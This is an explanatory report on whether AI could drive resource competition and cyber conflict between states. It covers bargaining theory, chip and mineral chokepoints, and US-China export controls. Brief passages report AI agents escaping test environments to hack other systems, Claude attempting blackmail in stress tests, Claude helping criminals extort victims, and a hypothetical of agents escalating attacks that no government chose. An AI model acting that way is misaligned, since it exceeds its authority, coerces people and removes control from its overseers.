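# Whether AI Systems Could Cause Resource Competition and Cyber Conflict Between States

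## What it means for AI to be a source of conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work only people could do until recently, such as writing computer code, recognising a face or planning a long series of actions. States want it for their economies, intelligence services and armed forces. For years, the debate about AI and international security was almost entirely about autonomous weapons. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes how that changed after systems that generate text and images arrived, and governments began to ask whether AI from ordinary companies could also set states against each other. Conflict here ranges from trade disputes and covert intrusions into computer networks to armed force, and AI may matter at some of these levels but not others.

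AI can play three roles in a dispute between states. It can be what the states are fighting over, as when the United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China and China objects. It can be the means of fighting, as when an intelligence service uses an AI system to search another country's power grid for weak points. Or it can be an actor whose unplanned behaviour starts or worsens the dispute. In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other systems, which could have caused a dispute if they had ended up inside a foreign ministry. The three roles call for largely different remedies. An agreement on chip sales, for example, would not stop an AI agent from hacking systems its developers never meant it to reach.

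Boulanin and his co-authors instead sort the dangers by cause, into misuse, accidents and structural risks. The two schemes overlap only partly. Structural risks, which are the effects of AI's spread on whole economies and societies, include conflict over the minerals, energy and water that AI consumes, but also unemployment and the unrest it could bring. They define misuse as a use that a technology's makers did not intend. That definition excludes a cyber weapon that a defence ministry commissioned and then used against its target, though such a weapon is plainly a means of fighting.

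A single AI system can also change from a means of fighting into an actor in the middle of a dispute. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use AI agents to attack and defend networks. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through more defences. The defending agent learns that acting against the attacker works better than only protecting its own network. Both sides' attacks grow more severe, though neither government chose this.

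An AI agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and networks without a person approving each step. A system that spends the night looking for flaws in a company's software is an agent, while a chatbot answering a request for a recipe is not. Older autonomous software followed known rules, which made its behaviour fairly predictable. Agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can respond differently to the same input, and their makers cannot easily see why.

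A cyber operation is the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems. The term covers acts of any severity, from the theft of a few documents to the shutdown of a power station. Resource competition is rivalry between states over a scarce good, where one state can have more only if another has less. States can compete in this way for chips from a factory already running at full capacity, but not for published research, which any number of states can read. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity, such as a move from spying to damage or from cyber operations to armed force, or in its scope, such as when another state joins.

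### Emergent behaviour

Much of the worry about AI as an actor concerns emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed or ordered and that arises from how a system was trained or how several systems interact. Writers on AI use the term for three things that have little in common except that they surprise people.

The source of conflict can be an unforeseen tendency of a single AI model. In controlled stress tests, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail company officials while pursuing a seemingly harmless business goal.

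It can also mean a property of a group that no single member has. The SIPRI essay compares an ant colony with a single ant. It also cites an experiment in which populations of language models settled, without central coordination, on shared social conventions, which one model could not have on its own.

Calling AI a source of conflict can also mean that the conflict arises from how systems interact across a whole market or network. In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-frequency trading programs reacted to one another's trades and contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the United States stock market that cost about $1 trillion. No program had to malfunction for this to happen. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes similar patterns in an imagined electricity market, including trading agents that herd, which makes prices swing, and agents that tacitly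 collude, which keeps prices high.

Darius and his co-authors use "emergent" only for behaviour of a whole system that arises from its components' interaction and that nobody could deduce from the components individually. By that definition the blackmail attempt was not emergent, because Claude could have tried it with no other agents present, whereas the shared conventions could not have existed without them. An agent that breaks into a network nobody told it to enter may likewise be showing a habit from its training or may have misread its instructions, and neither explanation requires other agents.

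The distinction matters for safety testing because a company that tests its model alone can look for that model's harmful tendencies but cannot find a group property. Agents that each behave well can still produce a bad result together. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva noted in 2025 that AI companies still did most safety evaluations in their own laboratories, and that no framework required or enabled them to test how their agents behave with those of other companies.

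### The bargaining model of war

Most conflicts of interest end without violence, so neither odd behaviour by a machine nor a shortage of chips is enough to explain why two governments would fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) introduced what is now the standard way of thinking about the exceptions. It starts from the puzzle that war harms both sides, so two governments that know this should both prefer some settlement to a fight.

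Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. War would cost each state 10, and each has an even chance of winning the whole prize. Each then expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from war. Both states therefore prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60, and B the rest, to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

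The width of the range is the sum of what the two sides would lose by fighting, here 20. Unequal strength moves the range without closing it. Had A been 80 per cent likely to win all along, A's share would lie between 70 and 90, and there would still be no reason to fight. Smaller losses do narrow the range. If each side would lose only 1 in a clash, two evenly matched sides would have to settle between 49 and 51. This matters for cyber operations because many of them carry little loss for the attacker, though a clash with smaller losses also does less harm when bargaining fails.

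The result depends on three assumptions. Both governments recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. They can also divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon found the argument that some prizes cannot be divided logically sound but rarely convincing, since states can nearly always add something else to the deal.

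One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. If A and B are each certain of victory, each expects 90 from war, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak state can make the same claims as a strong one, and a state that explains how it would win may ruin its plan. The problem is severe in cyber operations, because a government that proves it can enter a rival's network also shows the rival which vulnerability to fix.

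AI could add to the uncertainty. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while states cannot tell how close their rivals are. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of valuable tasks. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between AI systems and people, and observes that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can rise in jumps. States that rely on AI for their strength would face both difficulties in judging each other.

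Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its later strength. Suppose that A's chance of winning the even contest will soon rise to 80 per cent. B can then expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from war, so A can make B accept as little as 10. If B fights now, it expects 40. Both would gladly agree to a permanent fair share for B, but no authority above them could hold A to the agreement, so B attacks now, even though neither side has misunderstood anything. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, and it need not fear a later attack by A.

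A may be unable to buy B off in advance. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why by treating the prize as an income that the states divide anew in each period. Suppose the 100 comes in every year, and the damage from a war also recurs every year. A can give B the entire income in the first year. If A then takes all it can, B gets 10 a year and has collected 130 after four years. Fighting at the start would have brought B 160 over the same four years.

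Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, provided that both sides care enough about the future. The surplus is what remains of the prize once each side has received as much as war would give it. In the example the surplus is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, while the amount A can secure by fighting rises by 30, from 40 to 70. A could not then credibly promise B more than 30 a year, since A could always get 70 by force. If A's chance of winning had risen to only 60 per cent, A could credibly have left B as much as 50, and peace could have held.

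A first-strike advantage works in much the same way. If whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time, each side expects 55 from a surprise attack after the costs of war, and no split of 100 can give both sides that much. Fearon doubted that history offers a pure case of this, even in July 1914. He thought first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to resolve.

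The commitment problem also appears when the prize is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Chips and data centres are similar, since a state that gives way over them may bargain from a weaker position afterwards. But such disputes need not end in war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each concession shifts power only slightly, the states keep striking bargains and never fight. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts suddenly, and by Powell's formula, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Sellers can ship chips in small lots, which is a reason to think states could settle disputes over them without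 war.

AGI is the most likely candidate for a jump, but Fearon himself is sceptical. In the 2025 collection he argues that a state with AGI would still be open to nuclear retaliation, so reaching AGI first would not bring the sudden military advantage that could justify a preventive strike. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, emphasises leaders' beliefs. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive lead will reason as B does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) traces the dangers of an all-out race to this kind of expectation, namely that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but finds an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more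 likely than one to prevent a monopoly. That fits the model, in which a monopolist whose rival is catching up is in B's position.

Fearon's model leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while others suffer for it, though he thought both were important. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so if an AI agent breaks into a foreign network without orders, the intrusion doesn't count as a move by either state. It can matter in the model only if the victim believes it was deliberate and revises its view of what the other state can do or wants.

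### Would it have happened without the AI?

AI can be involved in a dispute without having caused it. A useful test is whether the dispute would have arisen, or gone as far, without the AI system. AI can also worsen a dispute it did not start. Beijing's claim to Taiwan dates from 1949, long before Taiwanese factories made the chips on which companies train AI, so AI did not create that dispute. But the chips could make each side willing to risk more for the island.

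The right comparison for judging whether AI caused a conflict depends on the role AI played. If a state used AI as a weapon, the fair comparison is with the human hackers or ordinary software it would have used instead, because it would probably have attacked anyway. If an AI agent acted without orders, the comparison is usually with no intrusion at all, since nobody would have sent a person to do the same thing. If states are competing over AI itself, the comparison depends on whether they would have wanted the same chips, minerals and electricity for some other purpose.

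Whether an attack would have happened without AI can depend on who carried it out. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used Claude to steal personal data and extort money, leaving it to select some of the data, set the ransoms and write the threats. Extortion of this kind is older than AI, and a skilled gang could have managed without it. But Boulanin and colleagues point out that AI gives this ability to people who would otherwise have needed technical skill and staff. Without AI, those people might not have carried out the attack.

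Nobody can rerun history to check whether something would have happened without a given event, and such judgments become less certain the further the outcome is from the event. In his 2025 essay, Fearon argues that even a superintelligent machine could not predict whether two states will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many small and effectively invisible interactions. The same sensitivity makes it hard to explain past wars. A historian may be fairly confident that a government would not have sent a particular diplomatic protest without an AI agent's break-in, but can have almost no confidence that a war five years later depended on it.

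Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, AI could make war more likely without anyone being able to show that it caused a particular war. The evidence would have to come from comparing many disputes, or from experiments in which researchers can rerun the same scenario without the AI.

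## What AI needs and how states compete for it

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips that use large amounts of electricity and give it off as heat. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. Most of what that money buys comes from other countries. A government that controls one of these inputs can use it against a rival only if the rival cannot soon get it elsewhere or do without it.

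### Chips, memory and chip-making machines

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A country that lost access to TSMC would need years to replace it. TSMC already knew how to make the chips, but its first advanced plant in Arizona, announced in May 2020, began volume production only in late 2024.

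Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make it in large volumes for the leading AI chips. A shortage developed in the months before the IEA published *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), and the agency expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The report also lists advanced packaging, the step that joins chip and memory, among the bottlenecks for new data centres.

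The hardest input to replace is the machine that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is its only commercial supplier and has never delivered one to China. The Dutch government licensed a sale to China in 2018 but did not renew the licence after American pressure. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype and that their government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips.

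Chips are a clear case of resource competition as long as chip factories run at capacity. More factories would ease the competition, but governments expect AI to change the balance of power before that could happen.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

AI chips consist mostly of silicon, so the minerals in the dispute between the United States and China matter more for the equipment around the chips. Gallium compounds go into power electronics, lasers and radar. Germanium goes into the optical fibre that carries data between data centres. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into the strong magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and the motors of chip-making machines.

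China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), an annual commodity summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS). The United States has produced none since 1987. Gallium is useful for coercion because there is no other large supplier, even though the United States needs little of it. American manufacturers use about 19,000 kilograms a year, around 2 per cent of world output, and the gallium metal the country imported in 2025 cost an estimated $15 million.

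That lack could be temporary, because refiners recover gallium as a by-product of turning bauxite, which is plentiful, into alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Schnebele estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia have about 100,000 kilograms of idle annual capacity, five times what the United States uses. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The USGS gives no date by which these could replace Chinese supply, but adding equipment to an existing refinery should take less time than building a chip industry. Replacing gallium with another material is harder, and many military uses have no effective substitute.

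Gallium is also not scarce in the way that AI chips are. The world's refineries could have made 1.7 million kilograms in 2025 but made only about 900,000, and Chinese companies could easily have made more. China's restrictions on gallium are therefore not resource competition in the strict sense, because more gallium for the United States would not have meant less for China.

Germanium production is harder to measure, because most producers do not publish their output. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, names China as the leading producer and exporter, but Belgium, Canada and Germany also supply the United States. A mine in Alaska sends ore concentrate to a Canadian refinery. Silicon can replace germanium in some electronics, and a special glass can replace it in infrared lenses.

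The bottleneck in rare earths is processing more than mining. China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, and the United States mined 51,000 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). But the United States imports all its heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes terbium and dysprosium, and between 2021 and 2024 all its terbium came from China. At least five American companies were building plants to separate or refine heavy rare earths in 2025, but none had yet sustained commercial production (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). China made catching up harder in 2023 by banning the export of its processing technology (Congressional Research Service, *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*). Substitutes exist for many uses but generally work less well.

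### Electricity, water and sites

The IEA estimates that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. World consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 per cent. The IEA expects their consumption to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world total, and consumption by AI-focused centres to triple. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85 per cent of current data centre demand, according to an earlier IEA study reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

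States can hardly take electricity from one another, and shortages are local. A data centre in Virginia does not reduce the supply to one in Inner Mongolia, because they draw on separate grids. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that a company can finish a data centre in two to three years, while power plants and grids take longer. The resulting disputes are mostly between developers, grid operators and residents of the same country.

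Countries compete for the equipment that produces and carries electricity. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and a turbine that goes to a data centre in Texas is not available to a utility in Vietnam. American data centre developers who cannot get a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, such a plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses, which adds to the demand for turbines. Some power equipment also depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

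Cooling water is even more local. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimates that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, only about a quarter of it for cooling at the sites and most of it at power plants and other suppliers. That is a tiny part of the water people use, but a single large centre can strain the supply of a dry district in summer. Operators can design the building to use closed loops or air cooling instead, though these usually use more electricity. States could dispute the water that data centres draw from a river that crosses a border, but distant countries do not compete for the same water.

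Any country with land, power and fast network links can offer suitable sites for data centres, so sites are not scarce worldwide. Governments compete to attract data centre investment, and a state that hosts a large data centre gains some leverage over whoever relies on it. The United Arab Emirates spent years persuading American officials to sell it top AI chips. In May 2025 it unveiled plans for a complex that would need 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE could provide the site but depended on the United States to allow the export of the chips to fill it.

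### Chokepoints and the tools of competition

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states can use trade links to coerce one another. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off and watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint and panopticon effects. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and European governments.

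AI chips fit the theory well, although American law doesn't automatically bind TSMC and ASML, which are foreign companies. But both rely on American technology, and under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American software or machines.

Export licences are the usual tool for exploiting a chokepoint. Officials first define the controlled good, for instance by a chip's processing speed. Exporters must then apply for permission, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials either refuse by default or judge each application on its merits, and they may attach conditions to an approval. They must then check whether the goods stayed where the exporter said they would. This step is the weakest because a middleman in a third country can resell them.

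Through licensing, a state also gets the kind of information that Farrell and Newman described. A Chinese official who reviews gallium applications learns which foreign factories need the metal and how much they use.

Governments screen foreign investment to keep rivals from buying companies that make technology the rivals cannot import. In the United States, a committee of government departments reviews foreign purchases of sensitive companies and can recommend that the president block them. In December 2016, President Obama stopped a Chinese fund from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of machines that deposit gallium nitride and similar materials on chips. Since January 2025, American rules have also restricted investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, to keep American money and expertise from helping to build them.

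A stockpile lets a country's manufacturers keep working for a while after a supplier cuts them off. At the end of 2025 American users held about 3,400 kilograms of gallium, enough for about nine weeks at their usual rate of use. In February 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals with a loan of up to $10 billion from its export credit bank. But a stockpile is much easier to fill before a cutoff than during one. The USGS's *Gallium* (2025) notes that China's licence rules required a committed end use for every shipment, which made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China.

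States use subsidies to replace foreign supplies when the market would not build a substitute. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories, and in 2024 China opened a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The sums for minerals are far smaller. In 2025 the US Department of War lent $150 million for a California plant to separate heavy rare earths and awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant that will recover gallium from industrial waste. Private investors have reason to hesitate because China could lift its export controls at any time and let prices fall.

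Supply alliances let states close gaps that none of them could close alone. American controls on chip-making machines would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling theirs, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. For minerals, the United States approved a $465 million loan to a producer of heavy rare earths in Brazil and is backing an allied gallium network that includes a refinery in Western Australia, as AL Circle's *US gallium strategy* describes.

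Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it, because the target then has a reason to pay for alternatives. Developing them can take a few years for a metal and more than a decade for the most complex machines. A state that expects to lose its advantage anyway may decide to use it while it can.

### The exchange between the United States and China

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that processed data as fast as the originals but exchanged it more slowly. In October 2023 the United States extended the rule to these versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

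China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to the USGS. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more entities. China banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day.

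The ban had less effect on gallium than on germanium. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to an estimated 25,000 kilograms, at an average price about 30 per cent higher than in 2024. Buyers evidently found other sellers, and some of the metal may have come from China through third countries. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67 per cent, although larger purchases of germanium dioxide made up for part of the loss. China's worldwide exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of the year were about four-fifths below their level in 2023, and the price in Europe rose from $3,150 a kilogram in January to $5,380 in October.

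In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including terbium, dysprosium and yttrium. The controls left Ford short of magnets, and it closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May. The average price of yttrium oxide rose by 42 per cent in 2025, according to the USGS's *Yttrium* (2026). The price of terbium oxide rose by about a quarter, while dysprosium oxide became slightly cheaper. The United States also halted sales of the H20 AI chip to China in April, then allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

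China announced its broadest export controls in October 2025. It added five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had done with chips. Rare earth exports for making advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After he met President Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. The April controls remained, but China began to issue general licences to selected exporters.

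The United States also relaxed its position. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a congressional committee, as reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

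Far fewer chips seem to have arrived, partly because the Chinese government held them back. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 without Chinese approval for large-scale import, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. China was turning away chips that the United States had agreed to sell, as a state might if it expected to be cut off again later.

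American officials meanwhile turned to a gap in the original controls. A Chinese company can rent compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued a rule that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China and several other countries (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). It also tightened licensing for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other states. This is an example of the panopticon effect, because control over chips lets the United States demand to know who uses them abroad.

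Both governments have extended their truce for short periods at a time. China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the pause on its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January but kept its ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The United States still prohibits sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling the dispute over chips.

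The mineral controls may already have influenced American decisions. Trump suggested in November that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. If so, the United States held back because of the mineral controls even though China had suspended them. Pausing the controls for two months at a time lets China keep threatening to reimpose them, but it also gives American buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

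### Attacks on data centres in the 2026 war with Iran

Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones in March 2026. The strikes came the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal feature. They damaged two data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain.

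Amazon said in mid-September that it could not reactivate several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) adds that customers had to move their work to other regions. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had also hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to Iranian state-linked media cited in TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Geo News attributes the damage Amazon described to the March drones.

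These were commercial cloud centres. AI raised their value as targets, but nothing suggests that the war began over them, and Iran would probably have attacked other American assets in the Gulf if the data centres had not been there. The strikes also exposed a weakness in the Gulf states' plan to host the world's computing, since a data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars and cannot be moved out of range. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but had still not signed a lease in September, though the Journal's sources did not say whether the attacks were the reason.

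## Whether competition for AI inputs leads to conflict

The argument that competition for chips, minerals and electricity will set states against each other has four premises.

1. AI gives a state a large advantage over its rivals.
2. That advantage depends on scarce inputs.
3. States that lack those inputs cannot get enough of them through trade or replace them with something else.
4. States in that position will turn to coercion or force.

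The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives the first a 70 per cent chance, and each later one a 70 per cent chance if those before it hold, should give the conclusion only a 24 per cent chance. The fourth premise also covers both economic coercion, such as export bans, which governments use routinely, and sending troops to seize a resource, which they seldom do.

### The advantage from AI

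Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a bold version of the first premise in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one to a few years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. A small lead could grow because AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, assuming that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power to test their ideas.

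History gives some reason to doubt that being first matters so much. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology through their whole economy, which took decades. On that view, a country with the second-best AI and many engineers who can apply it may do better than the leader. AI could spread faster than steam engines did, since a company can start using a new model the day it is released, but an army or a hospital still has to change how it works before it benefits much.

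Even a large economic advantage would not be enough to cause conflict, because states live with richer neighbours all the time. The danger comes from a sudden military advantage, though Fearon's objection is that nuclear weapons would still deter the leading state from attacking. The premise that AI makes a large difference is easier to defend as a claim about what governments believe. The US government would be unlikely to restrict its own companies' sales to a huge market if it thought AI made little difference.

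### Algorithms, compute and the lag of open models

The second premise depends partly on how AI improves. Developers can improve a model by training it with more calculations, which takes more chips, or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same calculations. If most progress came from algorithms, a state with few chips could keep up by having good researchers.

Anthropic's chief science officer takes a similar view of recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Kaplan warned that outsiders have usually overestimated the figures for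 Claude. One reader, backslashN (2026), worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that if strong models need so little computation, countries cannot slow the spread of AI by watching the largest clusters of chips. Another reader replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Most of their ideas fail, and they learn which ones work by training models. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. By that formula, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the rival's speed. The exponents are only estimates,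 but in any formula of this kind a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress too.

Some algorithms also mainly help those who already have many chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A state with little compute could read about the technique and gain almost nothing from it.

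Gains from better data depend less on hardware. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download such data. But the study's largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, about a ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Kaplan mentioned, and the relative gains from data and recipes may differ at that larger scale.

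The performance of Chinese models is probably the best evidence against the second premise. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, yet they publish strong open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run because the developer releases the numbers the model learned in training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon could buy any chip it wanted. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

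These figures are limited evidence for several reasons. The leading companies may have had better unreleased models for months. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its models' answers, which helps it catch up but not overtake. Chinese companies also had chips that they bought before the controls or under licence, rented abroad, or obtained from smugglers and domestic makers. Finally, test scores measure how well a model works, but a country's total use of AI depends on how many copies it can run. A government that wanted a million AI agents to search for software flaws would need enough chips to run them all, even if the model were free.

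The second premise therefore seems true for a state that wants to lead in AI or use it on a huge scale, but it's much weaker for a state that would accept being a few months behind.

### Trade, substitution and the 2010 rare-earth dispute

Whether a state can get enough chips depends on what it wants them for. A state that needs them for its hospitals and banks will eventually have enough, but one that wants to stay ahead of a rival will not, because any chip the rival gets reduces its lead. If both states want to be ahead, no amount of trade can satisfy both. Oil was different, since an army with full tanks gains little from more fuel.

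So far, neither the United States nor China has acted as though it could not do without the inputs the other controls. China has restricted imports of American chips that it could have bought, and American buyers found gallium despite China's export ban. The third premise fits ASML's most advanced machines better than minerals, because China has found no other supplier for those machines.

People who fear that states will use minerals as a weapon often cite a dispute between China and Japan. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships in the East China Sea, near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the trawler's captain. Just over two weeks later The New York Times reported that China had stopped exporting rare earths to Japan. At the time, China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply, and Japanese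 manufacturers depended on it. Japan released the captain on 24 September. The Chinese government denied that there had been an embargo.

China may have been telling the truth, at least in denying that it gave a formal order. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, checked Japanese import figures in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013) and found no consistent fall in rare earth imports across Japan's ports after the collision. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong reached a similar conclusion that year in *Did China Really Ban Rare Earth Metals Exports to Japan?* China had also cut its worldwide export quota for the year by about 40 per cent in July, two months before the collision, so supplies would have tightened anyway.

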